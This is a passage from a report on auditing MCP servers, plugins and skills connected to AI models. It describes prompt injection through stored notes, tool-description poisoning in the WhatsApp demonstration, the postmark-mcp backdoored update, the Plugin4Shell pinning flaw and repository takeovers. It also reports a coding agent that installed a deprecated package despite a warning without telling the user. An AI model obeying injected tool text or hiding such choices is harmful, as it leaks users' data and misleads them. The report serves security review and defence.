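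Neither integration could leak the notes this way by itself. The notes integration now emails only approved recipients, and the mail tool can't open notes. The notes company can't fix the problem alone, because its list of approved recipients doesn't apply to another publisher's tool. It could label text that came from other people, which might help the model but wouldn't force it to ignore the instructions. The host could require a consent prompt before the model sends mail in any conversation where it has read a stranger's note, or an application developer could leave out one of the tools. Shen and colleagues also say the host application should address this kind of attack, by isolating outside content from the rest of the model's context.

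In a well-known demonstration, Invariant Labs connected a malicious server to the same client as a trusted integration for the messaging service WhatsApp. According to the NSA, the descriptions of the malicious server's tools caused the client to expose the user's messages without notice or approval. Wang and colleagues add that the malicious tool appeared to provide a harmless fact of the day while the messages went to an attacker's phone number. An audit of the WhatsApp integration alone would not have found the attack. A brief test of both together could also have missed it, because the malicious server showed a harmless description at installation and changed it after the second use.

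No auditor can test every combination of integrations. With 20 other common integrations, there are 20 ways to add one to the notes integration and 190 ways to add two. It makes sense to choose combinations by what the tools can do, and to begin by adding one that brings in text from strangers, such as a web reader, and one that sends messages out.

### Record the findings and the conditions

The audit record should let a second auditor repeat the work. It should include the hash of the version tested, the date, the models and host applications used, the number of runs, the access the company gave the auditor, and anything the auditor didn't test. For each finding, the auditor should record what evidence would resolve it, so the company can't close it just by promising to be careful.

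| Finding | How the auditor found it | Evidence that would clear it |
|---|---|---|
| `share_note` accepts any recipient | By reading the code | The server refuses direct calls with unapproved addresses from both accounts, and no tool can change the approved list |
| `read_note` sends full notes to an analytics company | By recording outgoing traffic | The unique phrase no longer reaches the analytics company, even when a call fails, and the analytics company confirms that it has deleted the earlier copies |
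| The integration has permission to edit notes and doesn't need it | By comparing permissions with tools | The sign-in screen no longer asks for it, and an attempt to edit a note with the integration's credentials fails |
| Notes can leak through another publisher's mail tool | By testing the two together | The host always asks before it sends mail in such a conversation, and repeated tests confirm this; or the application developer keeps the tools apart |

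The traffic test has to include failed calls because error reports often contain the data that caused the error. The confirmation of deletion is weaker evidence than the rest because the auditor can't inspect the analytics company's systems. If no host or application developer deals with the mail-tool leak, the auditor should leave that finding open and state that the approval doesn't cover use alongside a mail tool.

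The record should also list the events that require a new review. For the notes integration, these would include a new or reworded tool, another permission, another outside address, an updated package and a change of owner. The notes company should repeat the hostile tests when a host application switches models.

### Support from official guidance

Published guidance supports most of these steps, in varying detail. The NSA and the Coalition for Secure AI give concrete measures. *A Practical Guide for Securely Using Third-Party MCP Servers 1.0* (2025), from the software security non-profit OWASP, covers many of the same measures, including least privilege, secure server discovery and human oversight. SC Media's *MCP servers emerge as new supply chain risk as real attacks accelerate* summarises the guide in three principles: understand a server's privileges, restrict and validate its behaviour,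 and monitor it while it runs. OWASP has a separate guide for people who build servers. Bastion's *OWASP MCP Security Guide*, a security consultancy's blog post, illustrates one of its recommendations with a tool described as querying a database that makes network requests, a mismatch that should trigger an alert.

| Audit step | Related guidance |
|---|---|
| Fix the version and list the parts | The NSA recommends an inventory with versions and patch history; the Coalition for Secure AI recommends hashes and a bill of materials |
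| Establish who publishes and runs it | The Coalition for Secure AI recommends verified signatures and a policy on approved sources |
| Compare descriptions, code and behaviour | The NSA recommends an organisation's strictest code audit, especially for newer integrations |
| Trace the data | The NSA recommends filtering outgoing connections |
| Cut permissions | The NSA, the Coalition for Secure AI and OWASP all recommend least privilege |
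| Test normal, forbidden and hostile inputs | The NSA and the Coalition for Secure AI recommend strict validation of inputs, which these tests check |
| Test beside other tools | OWASP covers interference between tools; the NSA recommends inspecting each tool's output before another tool uses it |
| Record findings and conditions | The Coalition for Secure AI recommends documented reviews and regular re-certification |

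Testing combinations of tools before release has weaker support than the other steps. The NSA describes the WhatsApp case, but its recommendations for chains of tools concern filtering and logging during use. Its advice is also based on known incidents and established security practice, without measurements of how much harm each step prevents.

Broader frameworks offer less help with an individual integration. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes an AI Risk Management Framework, and ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. Neither yet covers MCP's threats in detail, according to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025). Shen and colleagues consider the NIST framework valuable for governance but note that it doesn't list operational threats. A company could use the NIST framework to decide who must approve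 the notes integration, but would need another source for the test that catches the analytics leak.

CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced on May 1 that it had released guidance on AI agents jointly with five other agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is written for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate these systems, so its scope is wider than vetting one integration. OWASP's list of the ten most common MCP security problems is still a working draft, according to Nordic APIs' *Guide to the OWASP MCP Top 10*.

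### The 2023 audit of ChatGPT plugins

Researchers had a systematic method for examining integrations before MCP existed. Iqbal and colleagues collected known attacks on websites, phones and internet-connected devices, and kept those that a plugin, a user or an AI platform could carry out against another party. To find new attacks, they used attack trees, which break an attacker's goal down into the ways of reaching it. They assumed that no party could trust another. The three researchers revised the list over two months and arranged it by the parties involved and the attacker's goal. The final list has 16 goals, such as taking over a user's account or capturing requests meant for another plugin.

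They developed the list while examining the 268 plugins that were in OpenAI's store on June 6, 2023, and a few later ones. For each plugin, they read the manifest, which contained its descriptions, and the specification of the requests it accepted. If these suggested a risk, they installed the plugin and tried it in ChatGPT. They changed the list whenever they discovered a new kind of attack or found that one they had imagined wouldn't work.

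The researchers found examples for 12 of the 16 goals. They counted 37 plugins that could manipulate users, 35 that could harvest data, 27 that could help someone take over an account and six that could take over the model's session. These counts may overlap, so adding them may overstate the number of risky plugins. They also measure what plugins could do, not what their developers intended or did. For example, a plugin that manages a user's account needs access to it, which a dishonest developer could misuse.

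Some of the examples were nevertheless serious. ChatSSHPlug, a plugin for managing servers, asked users for their passwords or private keys. Reflect Notes, which let users save and reflect on their chats, claimed to use end-to-end encryption but received conversations without it. AMZPRO, a plugin for writing Amazon product descriptions, told ChatGPT to reply in English. Once a user enabled it, ChatGPT answered only in English for the rest of the session, even if the user never used the plugin. Expedia's description instructed ChatGPT to use its plugin for all travel questions. With two rival travel plugins also installed, ChatGPT sent requests to Expedia without asking which plugin the user preferred.

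The study could not show how the plugins handled data on their own servers, because the researchers didn't have that code. They also chose not to submit a harmful plugin to test OpenAI's review, since real users might have installed it. When they reported their findings, OpenAI replied that the issues posed no security risk to its platform, but the researchers disagreed. At least one plugin's developer had also reported a problem that only OpenAI could fix, and OpenAI had not fixed it.

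Directory rules now address several of these findings. Anthropic's rules would exclude the instructions in AMZPRO's and Expedia's tool descriptions, and OpenAI now forbids tools from asking for the whole conversation. The models have also changed, so the same descriptions might have a different effect today. The researchers' main structural recommendations were that platforms should host the plugins' code and isolate each plugin from the others, but publishers still run remote MCP servers themselves, and a model still reads the descriptions of different publishers' tools together.

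Shen and colleagues built their 2026 catalogue of MCP threats in a similar way, but started from the protocol. At each layer, they asked what an attacker could control, inject, forge or exhaust. They compared the resulting threats with existing frameworks, dropped those that nobody had carried out in a laboratory or in real use, and grouped the remaining 38 by the kind of remedy they need. This catalogue is more practical as a checklist because each entry points towards a fix. But an auditor who used only this list could overlook an attack that nobody has demonstrated yet. The 2023 list kept such attacks, including four goals for which the researchers had no example.

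### What an auditor can conclude with less access

An auditor with less access than the notes company provided would miss some of its faults.

| Fault in the notes integration | Source code and a private copy | Test accounts only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| `share_note` accepts any recipient | Confirms it from the code | Shows it for the addresses tried | May suspect it from the tool's published description |
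| `read_note` sends notes to an analytics company | Finds it in the outgoing traffic | Can't see it | Can't see it |
| The permission to edit is unnecessary | Confirms it | Sees it on the sign-in screen | Sees it if the company publishes its permissions |
| Notes leak through a mail tool | Reproduces the leak | Reproduces the leak | Can predict it from what the two tools do |

With source code, the auditor can make claims about cases that nobody has tested. For example, the code may show that the server checks ownership before it returns any note, whichever tool requested it. The auditor can run a private copy to confirm this and watch the outgoing traffic. The conclusion applies only to the version the auditor examined, and for many remote servers, outsiders can't check whether the publisher runs that version.

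Remote attestation can narrow this gap. The publisher runs the server inside a protected part of a processor, which produces signed evidence of which program it has loaded. A client can then refuse to connect if the program differs from the one the auditor approved. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends attestation but cautions that it doesn't protect against flaws in the approved program. If the auditor had missed the analytics leak, attestation would only have confirmed that the leaking version was running.

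With only test accounts, an auditor can prove that the server has a fault but can't prove that it has no others. If one account obtains the other's note, the server has a serious flaw, but a refusal shows only that the server blocked that request from that account. A dishonest publisher could also recognise the test accounts and behave well for them. The auditor could fairly conclude that the three tools worked as described and that the tests revealed no access to other users' notes, without giving an opinion on what the server does with data afterwards.

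An auditor without the code or an account can still read the listing, the privacy policy and any public tool descriptions, and check who owns the domain. These checks may reveal good reasons to reject an integration, such as an impostor's domain or a description written to capture unrelated requests, but they aren't enough to approve one, because the auditor hasn't seen the integration run. Local servers and skills are easier to audit from outside, because the auditor can usually download the files.

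### Self-review, platform review and independent audit

The notes company, a directory's reviewers and an outside auditor could all carry out parts of this procedure, and each has advantages.

| | Self-review | Platform review | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Code, settings and records of real use | The tool list and sometimes a test account; the files of skills and plugins | Public material, plus whatever the developer grants |
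| Independence | None | Separate from the developer, but the platform benefits from a large directory | High if the auditor can publish freely; lower if the developer pays and controls the report |
| Cost | Mostly staff time | Small for the developer; the platform pays for scans and reviewers | Probably the highest for each integration |
| Repeatability | The company can repeat its tests at every release, but outsiders can't see them | The platform can rescan everything, but outsiders can't repeat its full review | Others can repeat it if the auditor publishes the version, tests and results and they can get the same access |

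Self-review is the only one of these methods that can easily examine every release with full access, but developers tend to test what they meant to build. The notes company would probably have checked that `read_note` returned the right text, but it had no reason to look for copies of that text in its analytics traffic.

Platforms can apply one set of rules to thousands of integrations, so each check takes little work but has limited depth. Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that MCP marketplaces and hosting providers commonly lacked dedicated AI security teams and so couldn't examine submissions thoroughly. Some of these researchers work at Tencent, which makes a scanner for such checks and stands to benefit from demand for them.

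Independent auditors can publish findings that a developer or platform would prefer to keep quiet. Iqbal and colleagues did this, and also published their interactions with the plugins so that others could inspect the evidence. But they couldn't see the servers' code or make OpenAI act. Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration was also limited, because it showed that one attack could work but didn't review the full integration. Neither gives users a fixed version, the results for every tool or the conditions under which the approval ends, all of which the notes company's audit record would contain.

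The notes company could give an independent auditor its automated tests as a starting point. The auditor could run them, check that they fail when someone deliberately breaks the server, and spend the remaining time testing hostile notes and combinations with other tools. The company could then add the auditor's tests to its own and run them before each release.

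## Does approval still hold after an integration changes?

A review covers one version of an integration at one moment. If a directory approves a notes integration in March, the approval is evidence about the descriptions, code and outside packages as they were in March, and about who controlled them then. Any of these can change afterwards while the listing looks the same.

### What can change, and what a hash would reveal

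Four kinds of change matter most. The notes company could reword a tool description in a way that changes how the model uses the tool. It could alter the code on its own server. A dependency (an outside package the server uses) could get a new version. Or someone else could buy the account or repository the company publishes from, steal it, or claim it after the company has left.

Users can guard against some of these changes by pinning an integration, which means setting the host application to run only one version of it. They can identify that version by its number, which the publisher chooses, or by a hash of its files.

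| Change | Would a fixed version number reveal it? | Would a hash reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool description | Not on a remote server, which can send new text under the same number | Yes, if the host hashes the tool list and compares it each time |
| Code on the publisher's server | No | No, because the host never receives the files |
| Dependency | No | Only if the hashes cover every dependency |
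| Control of the account or repository | No | Not the new owner, but any change the new owner makes to the files |

Dependencies are easy to overlook. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) describes an MCP server on an administrator's computer at Corelight, a network security company. The server was pinned to one exact release and nobody had touched its settings, but over five weeks it ran with 15 different sets of dependencies. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the ones that handle encryption and sign-in tokens. The program that launched the server fetched the right release but ignored the project's list of hashes for its dependencies. Each time it rebuilt the installation, it took whatever versions PyPI offered that day.

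New versions often fix flaws, and the article doesn't report that any of the 23 packages was malicious. But each rebuild is another chance to pick up a hijacked package, which may be online for only minutes or hours. In June 2026, a worm on PyPI hit packages with MCP-themed names and targeted the keys of AI coding assistants. Corelight also reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. The recommended installation for 23 of these servers would fetch fresh dependencies, either at every launch or at every installation or build. The servers weren't a random sample, so the share may differ elsewhere, but the problem clearly extends beyond one careless project.

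### postmark-mcp

The clearest confirmed case of an update turning a published server malicious is postmark-mcp, an npm package that let AI assistants send email through the delivery service Postmark.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Before September 17, 2025 | The developer publishes 15 versions that work as described |
| September 17 | Version 1.0.16 adds one line, which sends the developer a hidden copy of every email |
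| September 25 | Koi, a security company, publishes its discovery |
| September 26 | OSV, a public database of software flaws, lists the package as malicious |

ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* gives the release date, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* gives the date of Koi's report. Two sources besides Koi support the main facts. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), which is based on information from Google's open-source security team, also dates the malicious behaviour to version 1.0.16, and Postmark confirms the sequence of versions.

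Postmark, which had nothing to do with the package, describes its developer as an impostor who built trust before adding the backdoor. Koi found that he had copied the code from Postmark's official repository, but also that he used his real name and had a record of legitimate projects. He didn't answer Koi's questions, so it is unclear whether he planned the theft from the start. Either way, a reviewer who tested any of the first 15 versions would have found a working email tool and no reason in the code to reject it. A check on who owned the service might have excluded the package.

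Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were leaking between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. It calls this a guess, which starts from 1,500 downloads a week and assumes a fifth were in active use. ThaiCERT counts just over 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared from npm. If that is the total for all versions, the package can't have had 1,500 downloads a week for long, and Koi's estimate is probably too high.

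There may be a second case, in which the publisher was also a victim. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) lists as malicious three versions of the MCP server from Postman, an unrelated company that makes web service testing tools. The November 2025 entry links to reports on Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through npm packages. If the worm was responsible, checking the publisher's identity would not have helped, because the malicious versions appeared under the real publisher's name.

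### OpenAI's daily scans

Suppose that on the same day, the notes company rewords the description of `search_notes` on its server, adds a tool called `delete_note` and removes `share_note`. OpenAI scans each published plugin's server daily, and the company can also request a scan right after making the changes.

OpenAI evaluates each tool's changes separately. If the new description of `search_notes` passes the automated checks, it goes live without a new package or any action by the company. If the scan flags the description, OpenAI holds the update and ChatGPT keeps using the old text. `delete_note` stays unavailable until it is approved, but a problem with it doesn't have to delay the change to `search_notes`. `share_note` disappears after the scan.

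The company can see the held description next to the live one. If it accepts the finding, it corrects its server and requests another scan. If it disagrees, it can appeal, and the review team considers all the held tool changes from that scan together. Automatic updates pause during the appeal, so the company must withdraw the appeal to change anything else. Changes to the listing or bundled skills need a new ZIP file and a separate review, and the company has to contact support to move its server to another address.

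This is a strong defence against a description that becomes malicious after approval. In OpenAI's directory, a change like the one in the WhatsApp demonstration would have to pass a scan before it reached the model.

However, the scan may not reveal a change in the code behind a description. The notes company puts new code on its server before OpenAI scans anything, and that code starts handling calls at once, so OpenAI can hold back new text but not new code. In fact, OpenAI tells developers to keep their servers compatible with the old tool schemas until the new ones go live. If the company changed `share_note` to send an advertiser a copy of each note but left the description alone, OpenAI would find nothing new in the text. The bad update to postmark-mcp was of this kind, since Koi says the hidden copy was the only change.

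OpenAI asks developers to keep their test accounts available for later reviews, so its reviewers could call the tools again. They would notice if a tool had stopped working or returned something new, but they wouldn't notice the advertiser's copy, because `share_note` would return the same confirmation as before.

### Anthropic's continuing reviews

Anthropic says in its directory policy that it conducts "both initial and ongoing reviews". Software must continue to meet the policy, including later amendments, and Anthropic may require developers to fix problems to stay listed. Developers must also maintain their software and deal with issues "within reasonable timeframes".

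The policy doesn't say how often the ongoing reviews happen or what happens when a connector's tools change. Anthropic's process for plugins is clearer, because Anthropic validates and scans every new version. If a connector on the notes company's own server changes in a harmful way, the policy lets Anthropic remove the listing, but it doesn't explain how Anthropic would learn of the change. OpenAI's published procedure is much more specific on this point, though Anthropic may do more than it describes.

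### Plugin4Shell

Plugin marketplaces also use pinning to try to prevent rug pulls. A marketplace reviews a plugin's code and records the hash of the snapshot it reviewed, and the user's coding agent is supposed to install only that snapshot.

In September 2026 the security company AIR disclosed a flaw in this arrangement. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, four leading coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI) requested the reviewed snapshot but never checked that they had received it. Anyone who controlled a plugin's repository could supply different code, which would run with the user's access while the agent still showed the reviewed version as installed.

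Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so when a marketplace approved a newer version, the wrong code could reach installed plugins without any action by the user (Help Net Security, *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*, 2026). *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a one-line fix in which the agent checks which snapshot it has after downloading the plugin and stops if the snapshot doesn't match the pin.

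AIR found the flaw in May and told the four makers in June. Their responses varied.

| Coding agent | Response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.179 and confirmed this to AIR on June 17 |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0, and AIR verified the fix on August 12 |
| GitHub Copilot | Microsoft had released no fix by the time AIR published its report on September 17 |
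| Gemini CLI | Google said on August 4 that it was retiring the program and would not fix it |

Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), an article on a small technology site, compared these responses with the companies' public notes. OpenAI's changelog lists the fix, but Anthropic's release notes don't mention it, so Claude Code users who read them would have had no reason to update quickly.

GitHub replied that its own site blocks the technique, according to ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, but the researchers pointed out that Copilot also accepts plugins from repositories hosted elsewhere. Both statements can be true, in which case a Copilot user's risk depends on where each plugin's code is hosted. Google advises Gemini CLI users to switch to its newer agent, Antigravity, which lacks the pinning system that the attack exploits. Switching avoids the flaw,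 but Google would need another way to keep a plugin at its reviewed version.

AIR sells a marketplace and a filter for plugins, and says customers using them weren't affected. It benefits from making the flaw sound serious, but the fixes from Anthropic and OpenAI support its account. AIR built working attacks on all four agents, which is good evidence that the flaw was real but not that anyone used it against real users. An attacker first needed control of a plugin's repository.

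A marketplace can't ensure by itself that users get the code it reviewed, because the agent installs the integration. Even if a reviewer examines the right code and records its hash, users are unprotected unless their software checks that hash.

### Repositories that outsiders could have claimed

A stranger can take control of a repository without breaking in. If a developer renames or abandons a GitHub account, the old name may become available, and whoever registers it can put new code at the address that a marketplace still lists.

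Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills exposed in this way, which pointed to seven repositories that outsiders could have claimed. Skills.sh listed 77 of them and SkillsDirectory listed the other 44. To test each case safely, the researchers registered the vacant account names and checked whether GitHub would let them reuse the repository names, but didn't create the repositories. They have kept the account names so that nobody else can take them.

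The direct exposure was small. The 121 exposed skills made up about one in 930 entries on the two sites. On Skills.sh, they had a median of 25 downloads, and the most popular had 2,032. GitHub protects the most popular repositories by retiring their names once they pass a certain number of downloads. But the researchers had to register each account by hand, so they tested only repositories with at least five stars. They probably missed other exposed skills.

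Links also break for more ordinary reasons. In the same study, 21,800 skills listed on the marketplaces were missing from their listed repositories. Marketplaces that don't detect missing code are unlikely to detect a change of owner. ClawHub is less exposed to takeovers because it distributes the files itself.

AIR reports that 925 skills were hijacked through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. Published summaries don't make clear whether criminals took over these skills or AIR did so as a demonstration, so 925 isn't a reliable count of attacks.

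### Servers that nobody will fix

An approval can also become outdated even if the integration does not change. Researchers may find a flaw in software that its developers have abandoned, and the files will still match the approved hash.

Glow Labs, a security company's research team, studied this problem in records of real coding sessions, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*. When a developer asked for a GitHub integration, for example, the agent chose an old reference server from Anthropic, although GitHub maintains its own. The old server's maintainers had archived its repository in May 2025 and no longer release security updates. Glow Labs found the same pattern in several coding products and with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

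In 98 percent of the sessions, the agent seems to have taken the package's name from the model's training data. In the other 2 percent, the user had asked for the old package by name. Glow looked only at sessions in which an agent had installed or suggested a deprecated server, so these figures don't measure how often agents make this mistake.

Glow found four serious flaws in the old servers. The worst was in a server for controlling a web browser. An attacker could use prompt injection to make it run any command on the computer, even though the user had approved only web browsing. When Glow reported the flaws, the maintainers said they would not fix the software but would consider marking the npm package as deprecated. Nobody has yet seen an attack that uses these flaws. The deprecated packages have had more than 17.3 million downloads since July 2025, though one user can account for many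 downloads.

A deprecation warning may not stop an agent from installing a package. In one session, the agent looked up the package on npm and received a notice that it was deprecated, but installed it anyway and didn't tell the user. Withdrawing a package isn't always possible either. npm lets owners do so only if the package has a single owner, fewer than 300 downloads in the past week and no other public packages that depend on it. The old GitHub server had six owners and 185,239 downloads in one week, so it didn't qualify.

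### Remedies and their costs

No single remedy covers all of these failures.

| Remedy | Helps against | Leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The directory hosts the code it reviewed | Repository takeover; changed code on a publisher's server | Flaws that people discover later | Running other companies' services |
| Signed and fixed versions | Malicious updates; changed dependencies, if the hashes cover them | Changed code on a publisher's server | Keeping the fixed versions up to date |
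| Renewed consent | New permissions; reworded descriptions | Changes the host can't see | Users' attention |
| Rescans | Changed descriptions and files | Changed code on a publisher's server | False alarms |
| Expiry of approvals | Abandoned integrations | Harmful changes before the expiry date | Reviewers' time |
| Recall of installed copies | Harm that continues after a listing disappears | Harm before anyone discovers the problem | Mistaken recalls |

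Hosting the reviewed code is easy for skills, which are files. Holzbauer and colleagues recommend that marketplaces keep snapshots that nobody can alter. For the notes company's remote server, the company would have to hand over its code and a directory would have to run the service itself, with users' private notes passing through the directory's machines. Doing this for every integration, as Iqbal and colleagues recommended for plugins, would be expensive and would make the platform responsible for many other companies' services.

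A signature shows who released a version, so it would not have stopped postmark-mcp, whose developer released the bad version himself and could have signed it. Pinning an earlier version would have protected users. Corelight showed that full pinning is practical by freezing five servers with all their dependencies. Over the next two weeks, the installed packages matched the original list at all 457 server starts.

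Frozen software becomes outdated. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of these mattered for security. Anthropic's policy requires local servers to use "reasonably current" dependencies, so developers have to keep updating a frozen server. James Lagermann, who led the Corelight work, checks the servers he maintains for known flaws every night and updates an affected one the next morning. Few small developers are likely to do this by hand. Waiting a few days before adopting each new version would avoid hijacked packages that last only hours, but it would also delay urgent fixes, and it would not have protected users from postmark-mcp, which Koi exposed after eight days.

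Renewed consent means that the host asks the user to approve an integration again after it changes. This makes sense for rare and important changes, such as a new permission or a new owner. If hosts asked after every update, many users would probably stop reading the requests, as some of Song and colleagues' participants had done with ordinary warnings. The host also has to detect the change or be told about it before it can ask.

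Rescans are cheap. At the per-skill cost Holzbauer and colleagues measured, checking every skill in their collection against its repository would cost roughly $500 to $2,300. False alarms are a bigger problem, because a mistaken flag on a live integration can interrupt people's work. OpenAI reduces this disruption by keeping the old description in use while it holds the new one.

Under an expiry rule, an approval would lapse after, say, a year unless the developer renewed it and a reviewer checked the integration again. An annual approval of the old GitHub server would have run out by May 2026, a year after the maintainers archived it. But expiry would add to the review queue and remove some simple tools that still work. It would also protect only people whose host refuses to run software with a lapsed approval, and the agents in Glow's study weren't choosing from a directory.

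Recall is easiest for a remote server, because the host can stop passing calls to it. Installed copies are harder to reach. The developer of postmark-mcp deleted it from npm after Koi contacted him, which prevented new installations, but existing copies could still send him email. A host application could check each installed server against a list such as OSV's and refuse to start a dangerous one. Glow's researcher Nadav Claude Cohen suggests something similar for deprecated servers, but warns that it works only if every host does it. The company that controls the list could also disable software that thousands of people rely on, so a mistaken entry could do a lot of damage. A recall also can't retrieve data that has already leaked, so Postmark advised users of the fake package to consider replacing any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

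## Why do developers see so little of the integrations they build?

A harmful integration can go unnoticed because the company that would recognise the harm often doesn't have the evidence. When a firm builds an assistant for estate agents on the notes integration, it can see the conversations in which a model decides to call the notes company's server, but not the server itself. The notes company runs the server but can't see those conversations. Each company can test its own part thoroughly and still miss a fault that arises from how the parts interact.

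### Who can see what

In the table below, the application developer runs its own product, such as the assistant for estate agents, and the model provider runs a host application, such as ChatGPT or Claude. The entries follow from how MCP divides the work and from OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules for integration developers. "Undocumented" marks points those rules don't cover.

| | Integration developer | Application developer | Model provider | Outside auditor |
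|---|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation | Only what the model puts into a call | Yes | Its systems process all of it; which staff may read it is undocumented | Only test conversations |
| The model's instructions | Only its own tool descriptions and server instructions | Its own; any that the model provider adds are undocumented | Yes | Only if someone shares them |
| The other tools connected | No | Yes | Yes | Only those in the test set-up |
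| Why the model called a tool | No | Can infer it from the conversation | Can infer it from the conversation | Can infer it from repeated tests |
| The server's code | Yes, but often not every outside package | Local server: yes. Remote server: only if the publisher shares it | Files of the plugins and skills it lists; not the code of remote servers | Only if it is public or the developer grants access |
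| The server's outgoing traffic | Yes, if it records the traffic | Local server: yes, if it records the traffic. Remote server: no | Remote server: no. Local server: undocumented | Only with a private copy of the server |
| Later changes to the model | Notice is undocumented | Knows which model it chose; notice of changes is undocumented | Yes | Notice is undocumented |

The model provider has the best view of the conversation, and the integration developer has the best view of the server. Nobody can directly observe why the model called a tool. Even a complete record of what the model had read before the call would not show which part led to it.

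In their 2026 conference paper *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh argue that this division is typical of AI products. Several companies supply the parts, and each can usually see and control only the parts it manages. The effects of one part carry over into the next, which Neumann and Singh call a cascade.

Their example is an imaginary mental-health chatbot that a company offers its staff. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and another firm's AI service uses these to classify the employee as in crisis. A third component passes a crisis plan to a language model, which writes a reply based on it. The company receives a formal report about an employee who may only have had a bad afternoon. Testing the language model alone would reveal no fault, because its reply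 suited the plan it received. Developers who tested the whole chatbot might notice the overreaction, but they couldn't tell which component caused it.

Neumann and Singh say most existing audits either examine a model or one component by itself, or treat the finished product as a closed box. Publishing the model's weights would help only partly, because the software around the model can remain closed. Agents make the problem harder. If an agent can choose its tools while it works, the companies involved may differ from one request to the next, and the application developer no longer knows in advance which tools to test together.

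The paper is a conceptual argument with a brief survey of earlier audits and no experiment. It gives good reasons to expect blind spots but can't show how often they lead to harm. Its claim that unintended failures become "inevitable" when no one can observe all the interactions is stronger than its evidence.

### Calls without their context

Suppose the notes company's server receives two calls to `share_note` within a minute. Each contains a note's ID number and an email address, and each comes from a signed-in user. The first user asked the model to send the plumber's quote to her sister. The second asked for a summary of some notes, and the model followed hostile instructions in one of them. The server logs the same fields for both calls, so the company can't tell which one is the theft.

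The missing context also hides ordinary faults. If `search_notes` finds nothing, the company can't tell whether the user has no such note or the model chose poor search terms. If the model misreads the tool's description and uses another company's tool instead, no request reaches the notes server, so the company can count failed calls but can't tell how many more calls a better description would have produced.

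Even the user's latest message may not explain why the model made a call. Neumann and Singh point out that saved preferences, an application developer's instructions and the platform's rules can all affect how a model handles a request. A user may have told the assistant months ago to keep her sister informed about repairs. If the model now emails the sister without being asked again, the notes company sees only an email that the user says she never asked for.

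Developers can lack visibility even before a model first calls their integration. In most of the sessions that Glow Labs examined, the coding agent seems to have gotten the name of an abandoned MCP server from the model's training data. The package's publishers could see its download count, but couldn't tell from it that models were suggesting the package. Glow's researcher Nadav Claude Cohen told Help Net Security that agents will keep installing such packages as long as the old names remain in the models. He doubts that model makers will update their models to fix this, because of the cost.

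Developers see so little partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules deliberately restrict how much of a conversation an integration may collect. The rules protect users from prying or dishonest developers, but they also keep honest developers from seeing the context they would need to investigate a strange call. MCP's confirmation requests can partly make up for this missing context. The notes company, for example, could check with the second user before sending her notes to a stranger, without reading her conversation.

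### Descriptions without their code

The firm that builds the assistant for estate agents can read the description of `read_note`, call the tool and check the reply. But if the notes company runs the server, the firm can't see the copy of each note that goes to the analytics company.

Reviewing a public repository isn't enough, because a remote server can run different code. OX Security's head of research points out in The Hacker News that an operator could start a server on an American address and later route the traffic elsewhere. An application developer that checked the location only once, for example to meet a client's rules on where data may go, would not see the change.

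OX tried to measure the problem in its *Plug and Pray* report, which covers 542,207 open-source components that it analysed between July and October 2026. The components came from npm, PyPI, MCP servers and skills. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OX reported three figures for MCP servers:

| Reported figure | What it may be a share of | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| OX found a source owner for 70 percent, compared with 93 percent of npm packages | All the MCP servers, or only those that OX flagged | Nearly a third have no identifiable owner |
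| 67 percent ran on infrastructure that the publisher controls | All the MCP servers, or only those that OX flagged | Outsiders can't confirm which code these servers run |
| 82 percent were malicious in the first version that OX observed | Almost certainly only flagged or malicious servers | Most had no clean version to compare with a later one |

The 82 percent can't be a share of all MCP servers, since that would make the great majority of them malicious. The 67 percent appears in the same passage and may also be a share of suspicious servers only, in which case it is weak evidence of where ordinary ones run. The article doesn't say how many of the 542,207 components were MCP servers, or how much evidence OX required to count an owner as found.

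The 70 percent is also hard to reconcile with Li and Gao's finding that 99 percent of the servers on four indexes had a public GitHub repository. Publishers' habits may have changed since mid-2025, OX may have counted mainly suspicious servers, or it may have required more than a repository link. OX is also a security vendor, so it benefits when buyers distrust what they have installed. An application developer shouldn't quote OX's 67 percent as the share of all MCP servers that nobody can verify.

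If the 82 percent figure holds for malicious servers generally, comparing each new version with the last would miss most of them, because they were harmful from the start. The backdoor in postmark-mcp, which followed 15 clean versions, would be the exception. However, "first observed" depends on when OX began watching, so some of these servers may have had earlier, harmless versions.

Application developers can also fail to see what local servers run, even though the code is on a machine they control. In the Corelight lab, where one pinned server ran with 15 sets of dependencies, the assistant started one server 162 times in a week. Its cache held 19 builds of the same release, according to Help Net Security. Anyone on the team could have opened the files, but they had no reason to look based on the settings and the version number. The risk was serious because the servers on that computer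 made more than 1,600 connections in a week to 11 management systems, including the company's firewall. James Lagermann, who found the problem, says every administrator he has talked to was using at least one server with the same fault, but he doesn't say how many administrators that is.

### A leak that looks normal in every log

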